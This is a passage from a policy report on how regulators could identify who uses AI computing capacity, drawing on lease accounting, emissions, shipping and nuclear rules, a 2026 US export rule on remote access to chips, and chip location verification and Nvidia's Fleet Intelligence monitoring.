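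The weakness is smaller for clusters built for one customer. A supplier's right to swap equipment prevents a contract from being a lease only if the supplier can exercise that right in practice, and would gain from doing so, throughout the period of use. The IFRS Interpretations Committee's *Compilation of Agenda Decisions Volume 8* (2023) discusses a ten-year contract for 100 electric-bus batteries. The supplier could replace any battery, but was not expected to profit from replacing one in its first three years. The committee decided that each battery was still an identified asset, and said the rules set a "high hurdle" for a customer to conclude otherwise. Moving a developer to other racks in the middle of a training run would probably cost a cloud company more than it gained, so a swap clause in a contract for a single-customer cluster might not prevent a lease.

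In accounting, it matters which machine is used because someone has to record it as an asset. An AI regulator usually has no reason to care which of two identical chips trained a model. A chip rule could therefore keep the test of who directs the work and drop the requirement for an identified asset.

### What happens to a leaseback in the accounts

IFRS 16 works well for tracking chips by use because a company that sells an asset and leases it back still shows an interest in it in its accounts. The seller first decides, under a separate revenue standard, whether the transfer counts as a sale. If so, the seller replaces the asset in its accounts with a right to use it. Otherwise, the asset stays in the seller's accounts, as in SpaceX's "failed" sale-leaseback. The developer that sold 60,000 of its 120,000 chips and leased them back would therefore remain connected to all 120,000.

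The amounts in the accounts are a poor measure of capacity, though. In a worked example in IFRS 16, a company sells equipment worth 1.8 million units of currency and leases it back for five years. The expected rent has a present value of 450,000, so the company records a right-of-use asset of only 25% of the equipment's earlier book value, even though it could still be using every machine. A regulator would do better to adopt the definition of control and count the chips separately.

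### Emissions: a choice of tests

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for reporting corporate emissions, needs a rule for which company reports the emissions from a leased asset. The present rule, summarised in Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2026), lets a company choose between two approaches. Under "equity share", it reports emissions in proportion to its stake in an operation. Under "control", it reports all emissions from the operations it controls, and chooses whether control means financial or operational control. Deloitte's *2.3 Control Approach* explains that a company with financial control generally reports 100% of an operation's emissions, even if it owns less than half.

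Equity share does not point to the developer in the chain, because the developer has no stake in the vehicle or the data-centre company. Operational control most naturally belongs to the data-centre company, which has authority over how the site runs. The definition of operational control is unsettled, and most members of a working group supported fully revising it in an April 2025 poll, according to minutes published by the GHG Protocol (2025).

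A draft in the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 2, Meeting #14* (2026) would drop equity share and recommend financial control. The group was still discussing how to treat leased assets. One option would assign emissions to the party with the asset on its balance sheet, and another to the party with the right to use it. If the developer had racks to itself, the second option would assign the emissions to the developer. But the draft takes its definition of that right from lease accounting, so it would have the same trouble with shared pools.

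The balance-sheet option has a different problem, because companies can leave leases of up to 12 months off their balance sheets. The draft gives the example of a company that runs a vehicle fleet on successive short leases, much as it would run a permanent one. Power generators on short leases can also produce significant emissions.

Another option is to make the lease test depend on which kind of control a company has chosen. The draft warns that companies might then choose whichever kind gave them more favourable emissions figures. The danger would be greater for chips, because the developer and the data-centre company could each choose a test that made the other responsible. A chip rule should therefore set a single test.

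The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has a useful way to prevent double counting. A company reports its direct emissions under "scope 1", emissions from the energy it buys under "scope 2", and other emissions connected with its business under "scope 3". The draft options would put a leased asset's emissions in scopes 1 and 2 for one party and in scope 3 for the other. A chip regulator could similarly ask the developer to report capacity as "used" and the data-centre company to report it as "supplied", then include only one of the two categories in its total.

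### Ships and nuclear material: who is in charge on site

The *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2018) from the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, gives safety duties to a ship's "Company". This is the owner unless another organisation has taken over responsibility for operating the ship and agreed to take on all the duties in the code, according to the full definition in an Australian marine order from AMSA (2011). That organisation can be a manager or a bareboat charterer, which hires a ship without its crew.

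In the chain, the data-centre company resembles a bareboat charterer and would be responsible for the duties if it had accepted them. If its lease did not mention them, they would stay with the vehicle. The developer is more like a customer that hires a crewed ship and chooses its ports. That customer counts as a lessee in the accounting example above, but not as the "Company" under the shipping code.

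The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. A ship's safety depends heavily on its crew and maintenance, so the operator is a sensible choice. Similarly, the operator of the chips is the right company to ask whether they are secure against theft or have left the building. But officials worried about what a model can do need to ask the company that decides what to train.

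The shipping code's default is worth copying for either purpose. The owner keeps the duties until someone else accepts them, so a ship always has a responsible company.

The Euratom Treaty of 1957, which created the European Atomic Energy Community, separates ownership from use more completely. Article 86 makes special fissile materials, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community. Article 87 gives states, companies and people an unlimited right to use and consume material that has properly come into their possession, subject to safeguards and other duties. A power company can run a reactor on fuel it does not own. The treaty also requires whoever operates a nuclear installation to declare its basic technical characteristics, and the Commission must require operating records that account for the material.

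Under this model, a public body would take title to the chips from the vehicle, and the data-centre company would have the right to use them and the duty to keep records. The developer would have neither, because it never possesses a chip. The treaty shows that inspectors can track valuable material without relying on title, but its approach depends on users having the material on their premises, and cloud customers don't have the chips on theirs.

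| Test | What decides | User if the developer has its own racks | User if the capacity is pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFRS 16 | Right to direct identified machines and take nearly all their benefits | Developer, for 140,000 chips | Data-centre company |
| Emissions, equity share | Stake in the operation | Vehicle or data-centre company, depending on the lease | Same |
| Emissions, operational control | Authority over how the site runs | Data-centre company | Data-centre company |
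| Shipping code | Responsibility for operation, accepted by agreement | Data-centre company, or the vehicle by default | Same |
| Euratom Treaty | Lawful possession | Data-centre company | Data-centre company |

Only the accounting test leads to the developer, and only when it has its own racks.

### What a drafter has to settle

A rule that defines the user as whoever directs the work has to cover two kinds of cloud contract. A&O Shearman's *GPUaaS contracts*, a law firm's guide to renting AI chips, distinguishes capacity that customers reach through the cloud from capacity on dedicated infrastructure. Dedicated chips are easy to count. For a shared pool, a rule can count the hours of chip time a customer receives. A developer that uses 100.8 million H100-hours in a 30-day month has used as much capacity as 140,000 H100s running all month, regardless of which machines did the work.

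The period over which a rule measures use matters as much as the threshold. If the rule copied the 12-month exemption for short leases in accounting, the developer could rent its 140,000 chips for 90 days without counting as a user. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips would do about 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, more than four times the threshold in the state laws. A contract that runs for years could also count as a short lease if it lets both sides leave on 90 days' notice and neither would lose much by leaving, because under IFRS 16 a lease lasts only as long as it is enforceable.

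A 30-day average would fit the existing thresholds fairly well, because a cluster at the capacity threshold needs about that long to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in practice. It would also cover a developer that rented a cluster four times as large for eight days.

A company can reserve chips and leave them idle. Microsoft's five-year contract with the neocloud Nebius commits it to pay up to an estimated $17.4 billion for dedicated capacity whether or not it uses the chips, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026). Under IFRS 16, a customer with exclusive rights to an asset controls it even when it is idle. The same approach makes sense for chips, because the customer could start a large training run at any time. But a rule should count chips only once the provider makes them available, or companies would report data centres that do not exist yet.

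A customer may have exclusive access to a group of chips without being guaranteed every machine in it. In his notes on the neocloud CoreWeave, Lockwood describes contracts that guarantee a customer perhaps 95% of a group of chips each month. A rule should count the chips the provider has to deliver, regardless of which machines it repairs or replaces.

Subletting can put several companies between a chip's owner and its user, as when Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again. The last company that decides what runs on the chip should count as the user. But each intermediary should have to name the company it rents to, because a regulator starting from the chips might otherwise be unable to find the user. That requirement should begin well below the main threshold, or a developer that rented moderate amounts from several providers would appear only in its own report.

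Companies may also share capacity. If two developers train one model together, attributing half the capacity to each could put both below the threshold, so each should count all the capacity used. If they only take turns on the same cluster, each should count just the hours it uses. Otherwise, every university that shares a national supercomputer might have to report the whole machine.

### A model definition

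The following definition is an illustration written for this report and does not come from any law or proposal. It concerns responsibility for AI development, so it identifies the user by who chooses the work a chip does. The American remote-access rule of November 2026, by contrast, is based on access to computing capacity.

1. A company uses computing capacity if it has the right to decide which programs run on it, whether it runs them itself or instructs someone else to. It does not matter who owns, holds or operates the chips, or whether the supplier may replace them.
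2. Capacity reserved for one company counts in full from the day it is available, even if idle, except while the supplier provides it to someone else. Shared capacity counts by the chip-hours the company receives.
3. A company that supplies or passes on more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) to another company must identify the recipient. If it cannot, the capacity counts as its own.
4. If companies jointly decide on the same work, all of the capacity for that work counts toward each company's threshold. They report it once and name every participant.
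5. A company must report if it and its affiliates together use an average of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s over any 30 days, adding up capacity from all suppliers. Chips count at their rated 16-bit speed, without sparsity.
6. A company that only sends queries to a model that another company runs does not use the capacity that answers them.

In the hypothetical chain, the developer would have to report 1.39 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s whether it had dedicated racks or a share of a pool. The data-centre company would have to identify the developer and any other customer with more than about 1,000 H100s' worth of capacity. The financing vehicle would have to identify only the data-centre company. Neither a leaseback nor splitting its rentals among three cloud companies would reduce the developer's total.

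The definition is weakest when one company runs another's model. If Amazon serves Anthropic's Claude to its own customers, clause 6 excludes those customers, but Amazon and Anthropic both have some control over what runs. Amazon provides the service and manages the machines, while Anthropic supplies the model and may set conditions on how Amazon offers it. Under Epoch AI's payment test, this capacity counts as Anthropic's, but under clause 1 it might well count as Amazon's. A drafter could add a clause assigning such capacity to the model's developer, which would suit a rule about model safety, but Amazon might be the better choice for a rule about access to chips.

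Clause 1 may also miss a company that orders a finished model from a contractor and lets the contractor make every technical decision. The contractor would be the user, although the client could still be the "provider" under the EU's AI Act. To identify the client, a regulator could ask the contractor who the model was for.

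## How does the American remote-access rule of November 2026 work?

Since 19 November 2026, whether a seller needs an American export licence for AI chips can depend on who will use them over a network. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added section 744.24 to the export regulations. It requires a licence if the seller knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to a company from China or another listed country. This applies even if the data centre's owner is Malaysian, German or American, and even if the company using the computing power owns no chips, leases no machines and has no staff in the building.

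BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided. The rule uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI, in line with a recent executive order.

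### Which chips count, and how many

The rule covers the advanced chips that BIS already controlled, servers and other equipment containing them, and related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, which BIS lists separately. American export rules often exempt foreign products with a small share of American content, but a seller cannot use that exemption here if it knows of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

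A data centre crosses the threshold when it gives covered companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". The aggregate is the sum of total processing performance (speed times bit length) over all the chips in a group. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number needed is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

The 758th H100 therefore crosses the threshold. An H100 has the same TPP at 16 bits as at 8, because it does half as many operations per second on numbers twice as long. Using TPP avoids the ambiguity about number formats in Executive Order 14110.

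It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 223 of its B300s are enough. Nvidia sells both in racks of 72, so five racks of B200s or four racks of B300s would reach it. INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold.

The threshold is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence. It is also low compared with the thresholds in the laws on AI developers. At 40% of their rated speed, 758 H100s would need about six months to do 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, and more than five years to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP in the American state laws. But BIS wanted to cover running models as well as training them, and companies can run an advanced model on far fewer chips than it took to train.

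### One data centre or several

The threshold applies only to the computing power that covered companies receive, so the size of the data centre does not matter. A Chinese company renting 500 of the 100,000 H100s in a large data centre is below the threshold, while one renting all 800 in a small data centre is above it.

BIS adds up access across "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. The links can be physical or digital. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 in Jakarta. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP. If the operator runs them as one pool, the total is about 15.8 million and the seller needs a licence.

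If the two sites are unconnected, neither reaches the threshold, and separate operators might not know about each other's contracts. The hypothetical developer that rented from three cloud companies showed the same weakness. The weakness does less harm here because the threshold is so low. A company would need more than 130 unconnected suppliers to assemble 100,000 H100s this way, and it could not easily train one large model across them.

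It is less clear whether several restricted customers count together. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same data centre. Together they have access to 19 million TPP, but each has only 6.3 million. BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one part of its explanation of the rule and to "companies" in another. The law firms' summaries vary in the same way. A data-centre operator with many small Chinese customers has good reason to ask BIS about this during the comment period.

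### Who is a restricted user?

The restriction applies to the same companies as the 2023 control, based on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 arms-embargoed countries besides Macau, two more than the National Law Review counts. Both sources include China.

The licence requirement therefore depends both on whether a company receives computing power and on where the company is headquartered and who owns it. A French company and a Chinese company could rent identical racks in Frankfurt and train the same model, but only the Chinese company's contract could require a licence. This distinction suits an export control aimed at particular countries, but a rule about model safety would have no reason to treat the two developers differently.

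The test depends partly on ownership, so it has some of the problems of ownership tests. According to the National Law Review, BIS wants customer checks to cover direct and indirect ownership or control so that companies cannot escape the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says this may widen the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further, describing the rule as covering any entity that people or companies in a listed country own or control. Under that reading, the rule would cover a start-up with its headquarters in Singapore and a controlling shareholder in Shanghai. The narrower wording about headquarters and parents might not cover it, especially if the shareholder is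 a person rather than a company.

### The customer's customers

The rule can apply even when a Chinese company is not the data centre's direct customer, because it covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company, directly or indirectly. BIS gives the example of a customer outside the listed countries that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them or provides models to it. A seller with reason to know of such an arrangement may need a licence even if no Chinese company appears in the data centre's contracts.

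This goes further than the model definition in the previous section, which left out companies that only send queries to someone else's model. If a developer in Singapore rents 2,000 H100s and sells chatbot access to a Chinese bank, among other customers, it is arguably providing a model to a Chinese company. Counting all 2,000 chips as serving the bank would make little sense. Counting only the bank's share would be more reasonable, but the data-centre operator probably can't measure it.

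### What a seller has to find out

The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows at the time of the sale. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. This standard is more lenient than the suspended Affiliates Rule, which did not excuse honest mistakes. However, a seller can't protect itself by not asking questions.

Suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data-centre company in Frankfurt. The sale would go roughly as follows:

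1. The seller asks for the results of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer.
2. If these show that restricted companies will get more than 12 million TPP, the seller applies for a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case.
3. If the data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.
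4. If the seller finds no problem, it can ship without a licence under this section. It keeps its records, and tells the buyer in writing that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's permission.

BIS can also tell an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular customer or destination, even if the company's own checks found nothing.

The third step may have the most practical effect, because it gives data centres a commercial reason to disclose their customers. An operator that keeps its customer list secret may be unable to buy chips. But the information goes to the seller, who may also supply a competitor, and BIS sees the information only if it asks or someone applies for a licence.

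### When the use changes later

A data centre may have no Chinese customers when it buys its chips but sign one a year later. The rule treats this as a "transfer (in-country)", a term the export regulations already use for a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. The transfer needs a licence even though the chips stay in the same racks. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies to whoever possesses the chips, even if they were not part of the original sale.

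BIS puts the duty to apply on the data centre's owner, its operator "or other party making the transfer". In a leasing arrangement like Valor's, these could be different companies. The operator is the most natural applicant because it signs the new customer. A financing vehicle might learn of a new customer only if its lease requires the lessee to tell it. However, losing access to future chips could reduce the value of its investment. Katten therefore advises lenders to check customers before financing a data centre and to treat breaches of the export rules as a possible default.

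The text of section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States, according to the National Law Review, because chips that never leave the country have not been exported. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s in Texas would not trigger the requirement. BIS might have other ways to deal with that customer, but the rule does not give it a list of foreign companies using American data centres.

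### Data centres that already serve Chinese companies

Operators that provided computing power above the threshold before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is apparently not enough, so an operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS is slow.

The legal basis for this deadline is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify the prohibition these licences would lift. The chips are already in place and their use has not changed, so it is hard to see what export or transfer BIS would be licensing. It is also unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

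The threatened restrictions may matter more to a foreign operator than a fine that the United States would have trouble collecting. A data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will lose customers. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or sanctions on the companies involved.

### The exemption for recommender systems

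The licence requirement does not apply if the data centre provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system". This is a tool that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, like those used by online shops and social media companies. A system that generates text, images, video or software does not qualify. The supplier must send BIS details of the customer, the TPP provided and its checks.

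ByteDance shows why the exemption is valuable and why it may be hard to police. The company needs a great deal of computing power to choose videos for its users, but it also develops language models, and both kinds of work can run on the same chips. A cluster used for ranking videos by day and training a chatbot at night would not qualify, because the exempt use must be exclusive. However, an ownership record or a contract would not reveal the training.

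BIS's explanation also seems to contradict the exemption. According to Katten, BIS says elsewhere that existing operators serving recommender systems can continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm with BIS that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### A separate requirement for five countries

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS chose these countries because it thinks the risk of chips being diverted from them is high. No licence is required under this provision if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter sends BIS monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports include the parties to each sale and their ultimate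 parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product and its TPP, and the quantity.

This exemption depends on ownership and does not remove the duty under section 744.24. For example, the Chinese company Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Oracle is American, so it could receive chips in Malaysia without the country licence. It would still need a licence to provide that much computing power to Tencent, because the chips would exceed the threshold about 130 times over even if they were all H100s.

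### The January condition and Nvidia's limit

BIS had already begun to ask about remote users of chips inside China. Its January 2026 policy on exports to China covers chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 and limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what customers in the United States receive (Federal Register, 2026). The policy also requires the recipient to screen its customers and the exporter to list certain remote users. BIS receives these names before it grants a licence, whereas section 744.24 relies on the seller to decide whether a licence is necessary.

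The Financial Times reported that from the summer of 2026 Nvidia set its own limit, telling cloud companies worldwide to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* adds that sales staff gave the instruction orally and that it applied only to future contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

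Accounts differ on what the 51% measures. TechRadar refers at one point to revenue from customers outside China, while Tom's Hardware refers to services for non-Chinese firms. Business from a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore would count toward the 51% only under TechRadar's version. Under either version, a data centre with 10,000 H100s might rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies. Those chips total nearly 78 million TPP, more than six times BIS's threshold, so a cloud company that meets Nvidia's requirement may still need a licence.

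### Can BIS regulate a service?

BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and critics doubt that this authority extends to renting out computing power. In 2014 BIS repeated its 2009 position that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to its customer, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress described as an expansion of BIS's powers. WilmerHale concludes that BIS may lack authority for some parts of the rule.

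BIS can answer that it still regulates goods. It calls the new control "a logical extension" of the existing ones, and chip export licences have often depended on what the buyer will do with the chips. The argument is strongest for new shipments. It is also fairly strong when an operator signs a Chinese customer later, because a change of end use within a country already counts as a transfer. It is weakest for the 90-day deadline, where neither the chips nor their use has changed.

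Congress could settle the matter with either of two bills. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, but by mid-November 2026 the bill had been waiting in the Senate for more than ten months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The annual defence bill, which was still moving through Congress on 4 December 2026, included remote-access provisions from the AI Overwatch Act, another bill on chip exports. Neither measure was law then, so BIS was relying on its existing powers.

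A new law would not necessarily validate BIS's earlier actions, and a company could even cite it to argue that BIS had lacked the power to take them.

### Did the duty begin in 2023?

BIS bases its claim about earlier rentals on the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 control, section 744.23. It now reads that phrase as including a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this control to report themselves.

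The two tests cover different rentals. The table supposes that a single Chinese company rents H100s in a foreign data centre.

| Data centre's H100s | Rented by the Chinese company | Share | TPP | Older control, as BIS reads it | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Applies | Does not apply |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 7.9 million | Does not apply | Does not apply |
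| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 31.7 million | Does not apply | Applies |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | 95 million | Applies | Applies |

On this reading, the older control has no minimum size, so it would cover a company that rents 60 of a data centre's 100 chips. A Chinese company could also fall outside the older control without giving up any chips if the data centre expanded.

The word "for" gives BIS's interpretation some support. But the phrase does not include the 50% figure, and cloud companies could reasonably have relied on the advice from 2009 and 2014. Wiley says American controls did not prevent data centres from offering remote access before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

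The answer matters to operators that now need a licence, because an application that describes a long-standing Chinese tenant with 60% of the capacity could be evidence of past violations. BIS's invitation to self-report suggests that it might use applications that way. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer before making a disclosure. It is also not entirely clear how BIS would treat new applications for such tenants. It reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, but direct sales to Chinese companies generally face a presumption of denial, and a tenant that uses most of the capacity falls somewhere between the two.

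### The burden on foreign operators

To satisfy an American supplier, a Singaporean cloud company may now have to find out who owns its customers, who their customers are and what their work is for. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to this information. A reseller may also refuse to name its customers for fear that the operator will approach them directly. The foreign data centres of American companies, including Oracle and Microsoft, have the same duties under section 744.24.

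In BIS's defence, only the operator and its customers know who receives the computing power, so any rule based on use has to rely on them for that information. The threshold also means that operators with only a few small Chinese customers don't need a licence, though they still have to do enough checking to show that they are below it. This checking will be easiest for an operator with one large tenant and hardest for one that sells through brokers.

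Chinese technology companies have been the biggest customers of data centres in Southeast Asia. A Singapore-based company told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. The company was complaining about Nvidia's limit, but an operator refused by BIS would have the same difficulty.

### The effect on competition with China

The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably in the short term. Tom's Hardware reports that China's supply of domestic AI chips may reach 3.5 million in 2026, against demand of well over 5 million. Renting chips abroad has helped fill the gap. Moonshot, for instance, has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe to run its models. A cluster of 8,000 chips with the B200's rating has 288 million TPP, 24 times the threshold, so BIS could now decide whether the deal goes ahead.

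Nvidia objects that customers who cannot use American chips will turn to foreign ones. In its statement on the reported limit, it argued that if the world's cloud companies adopt foreign chips, developers will build models and applications for those chips too. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument because it earns money from every chip it sells. The shortage in China also suggests that Huawei and its competitors could not supply many foreign data centres soon. But a Chinese chip maker that is sure of its domestic customers can invest more confidently, so the objection may carry more weight over five years than over one.

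Closing the rental route could also increase smuggling. A rack of B300 chips that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026. If BIS refuses most licences, some Chinese companies may buy smuggled chips at the higher price, and BIS would lose the advantages of supervised rental. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could avoid this by approving some supervised rentals, but it has not yet said which ones it would accept.

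## How can a regulator locate chips whoever owns them?

A sale-and-leaseback changes who owns chips but not where they are. When the hypothetical developer sold half of its 120,000 H100s and leased them back, an inspector would have counted 120,000 chips in its data centre both before and after the sale. A record that links each chip's serial number to a building therefore stays accurate when ownership changes, and becomes inaccurate only if someone moves the chips without reporting it.

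Keeping a record of chips' locations is easier if one organisation is responsible for it. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a single organisation know where each exported chip should be, even if the chip changes hands several times. This organisation could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. It would also need location verification, meaning evidence of a chip's position that does not rely on the holder's word.

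### Timing a reply

GPS is poorly suited to this, because satellite signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and a smuggler can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Many researchers prefer delay-based verification, which works as follows:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key (a secret code stored inside it) and sends it back.
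3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the round trip took.
4. The server converts that time into a maximum distance, because no signal travels faster than light.

Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, and light travels about 300 km per millisecond:

300 km × 5 = 1,500 km

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed:

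200 km × 5 = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within 1,500 km of the server, or within about 1,000 km if the signal travelled through fibre all the way. The larger limit is safer, because a radio link could carry the signal faster than fibre for part of the route.

The chip may be much closer than either limit because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A regulator could subtract an estimated signing time to get a tighter limit, but that limit would be too low if the chip signed faster than expected.

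Even a loose limit can be enough for export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. If a server in Singapore received the chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip could not be in mainland China or on Hainan, an island nearly 2,000 km away, though it could be in Jakarta. Near a border, the regulator needs a much faster reply. If a data centre is 100 km from the border, a server next door to it would have to receive the reply within 1 millisecond over fibre to show that the chip had not crossed.

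### Several servers and one key

Each server's measurement puts the chip somewhere inside a circle, and the chip must be where all the servers' circles overlap. Suppose two servers 1,500 km apart each receive a reply from the chip in 10 milliseconds. At fibre speed, each circle covers about 3.1 million square kilometres, but the overlap covers about 450,000. Servers closer to the chip reduce the area further.

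The chip's holder can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply might mean that the chip has moved, the network is busy or the holder is stalling. CSET therefore treats these checks as a source of leads for physical inspections.

All of this depends on keeping the private key inside the chip. While the key stays there, a decoy computer in Malaysia has to forward each challenge to the real chip in China and wait for the answer, which slows the reply. If smugglers extracted the key, they could put it on an ordinary computer in Malaysia and answer every challenge from there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this the main security issue and think chips will probably need better protection against tampering.

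### A test on rented chips

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports a test of a related method on chips rented from cloud providers. The researchers first measured delays between a machine supposedly in Sofia and 30 points around the world. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out nine decoy locations, including New York and Sydney, but not Reykjavik.

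They then used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small devices that measure internet connections. To locate an Nvidia B200, they had 169 of these devices time their connections to the machine. They discarded one device because its time was impossibly short for its registered position. The others placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 decoys. The closest device had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 km at fibre speed. For an older V100 chip, which had no such device nearby, the result was 270 km.

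These results are precise enough to check which country a machine is in, at least away from borders. But the researchers compared them with the locations the provider claimed and did not visit the sites. They also timed the connection to the host computer, not a reply signed by the chip, so a provider could in principle have placed a relay in the right city and kept the chip elsewhere.

To detect such a relay, Alpay and Alpay measured tiny differences in how long each part of a chip takes to reach its memory. The pattern of these differences stayed almost unchanged during six hours of heavy use and distinguished two chips of different models. A regulator would also need to tell apart two chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay did not test this, but they cite earlier work suggesting that it is possible.

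Estimates of the cost of location verification vary. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Google's parent, Alphabet, may already do something similar. Two sources told Reuters that it tracks its own TPUs across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

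### What Fleet Intelligence records

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitoring service began as an optional tool for data-centre operators. The operator installs a small open-source program on each server. The program sends each chip's utilisation, power use, temperature, errors and software versions to Nvidia's cloud service.

On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two newest generations, the service also performs attestation. Each chip signs measurements of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and Nvidia compares them with the expected values daily or on request. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but it does not show where the chip is.

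Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* does not describe any measurement of a machine's location. A newly added machine appears as "Unassigned" until the operator places it in a "compute zone", which can represent a data centre, a state or a country. An operator could assign a machine in Shenzhen to a zone called Johor, and the guide describes no check that would detect the mismatch.

Nvidia may be able to do more than the guide describes. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* also reports that Nvidia has developed software that estimates a chip's position from network delays. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that when Nvidia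 made the service compulsory for some customers, it did not explain how it would check locations during audits. If Nvidia relies on the operator's labels, a regulator still has to trust the operator about where the chips are.

### Who has to use it, and who sees the data

Nvidia reportedly first required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use Fleet Intelligence if they wanted to become official partners. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that all neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, but that it has not disclosed any penalties for companies that fail to comply.

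The service covers more than 100,000 chips, only about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. The announced requirement also does not mention American cloud companies' foreign data centres, and it is unclear whether a telecoms company such as Indosat counts as a neocloud.

Operators can view their own fleets on a dashboard. The data passes through Nvidia's cloud, but Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's location data. BIS would apparently see this data during an audit. By default the service keeps data for 365 days, so an audit two years after a sale might find no record of the chip's first year unless the operator had chosen to keep data longer.

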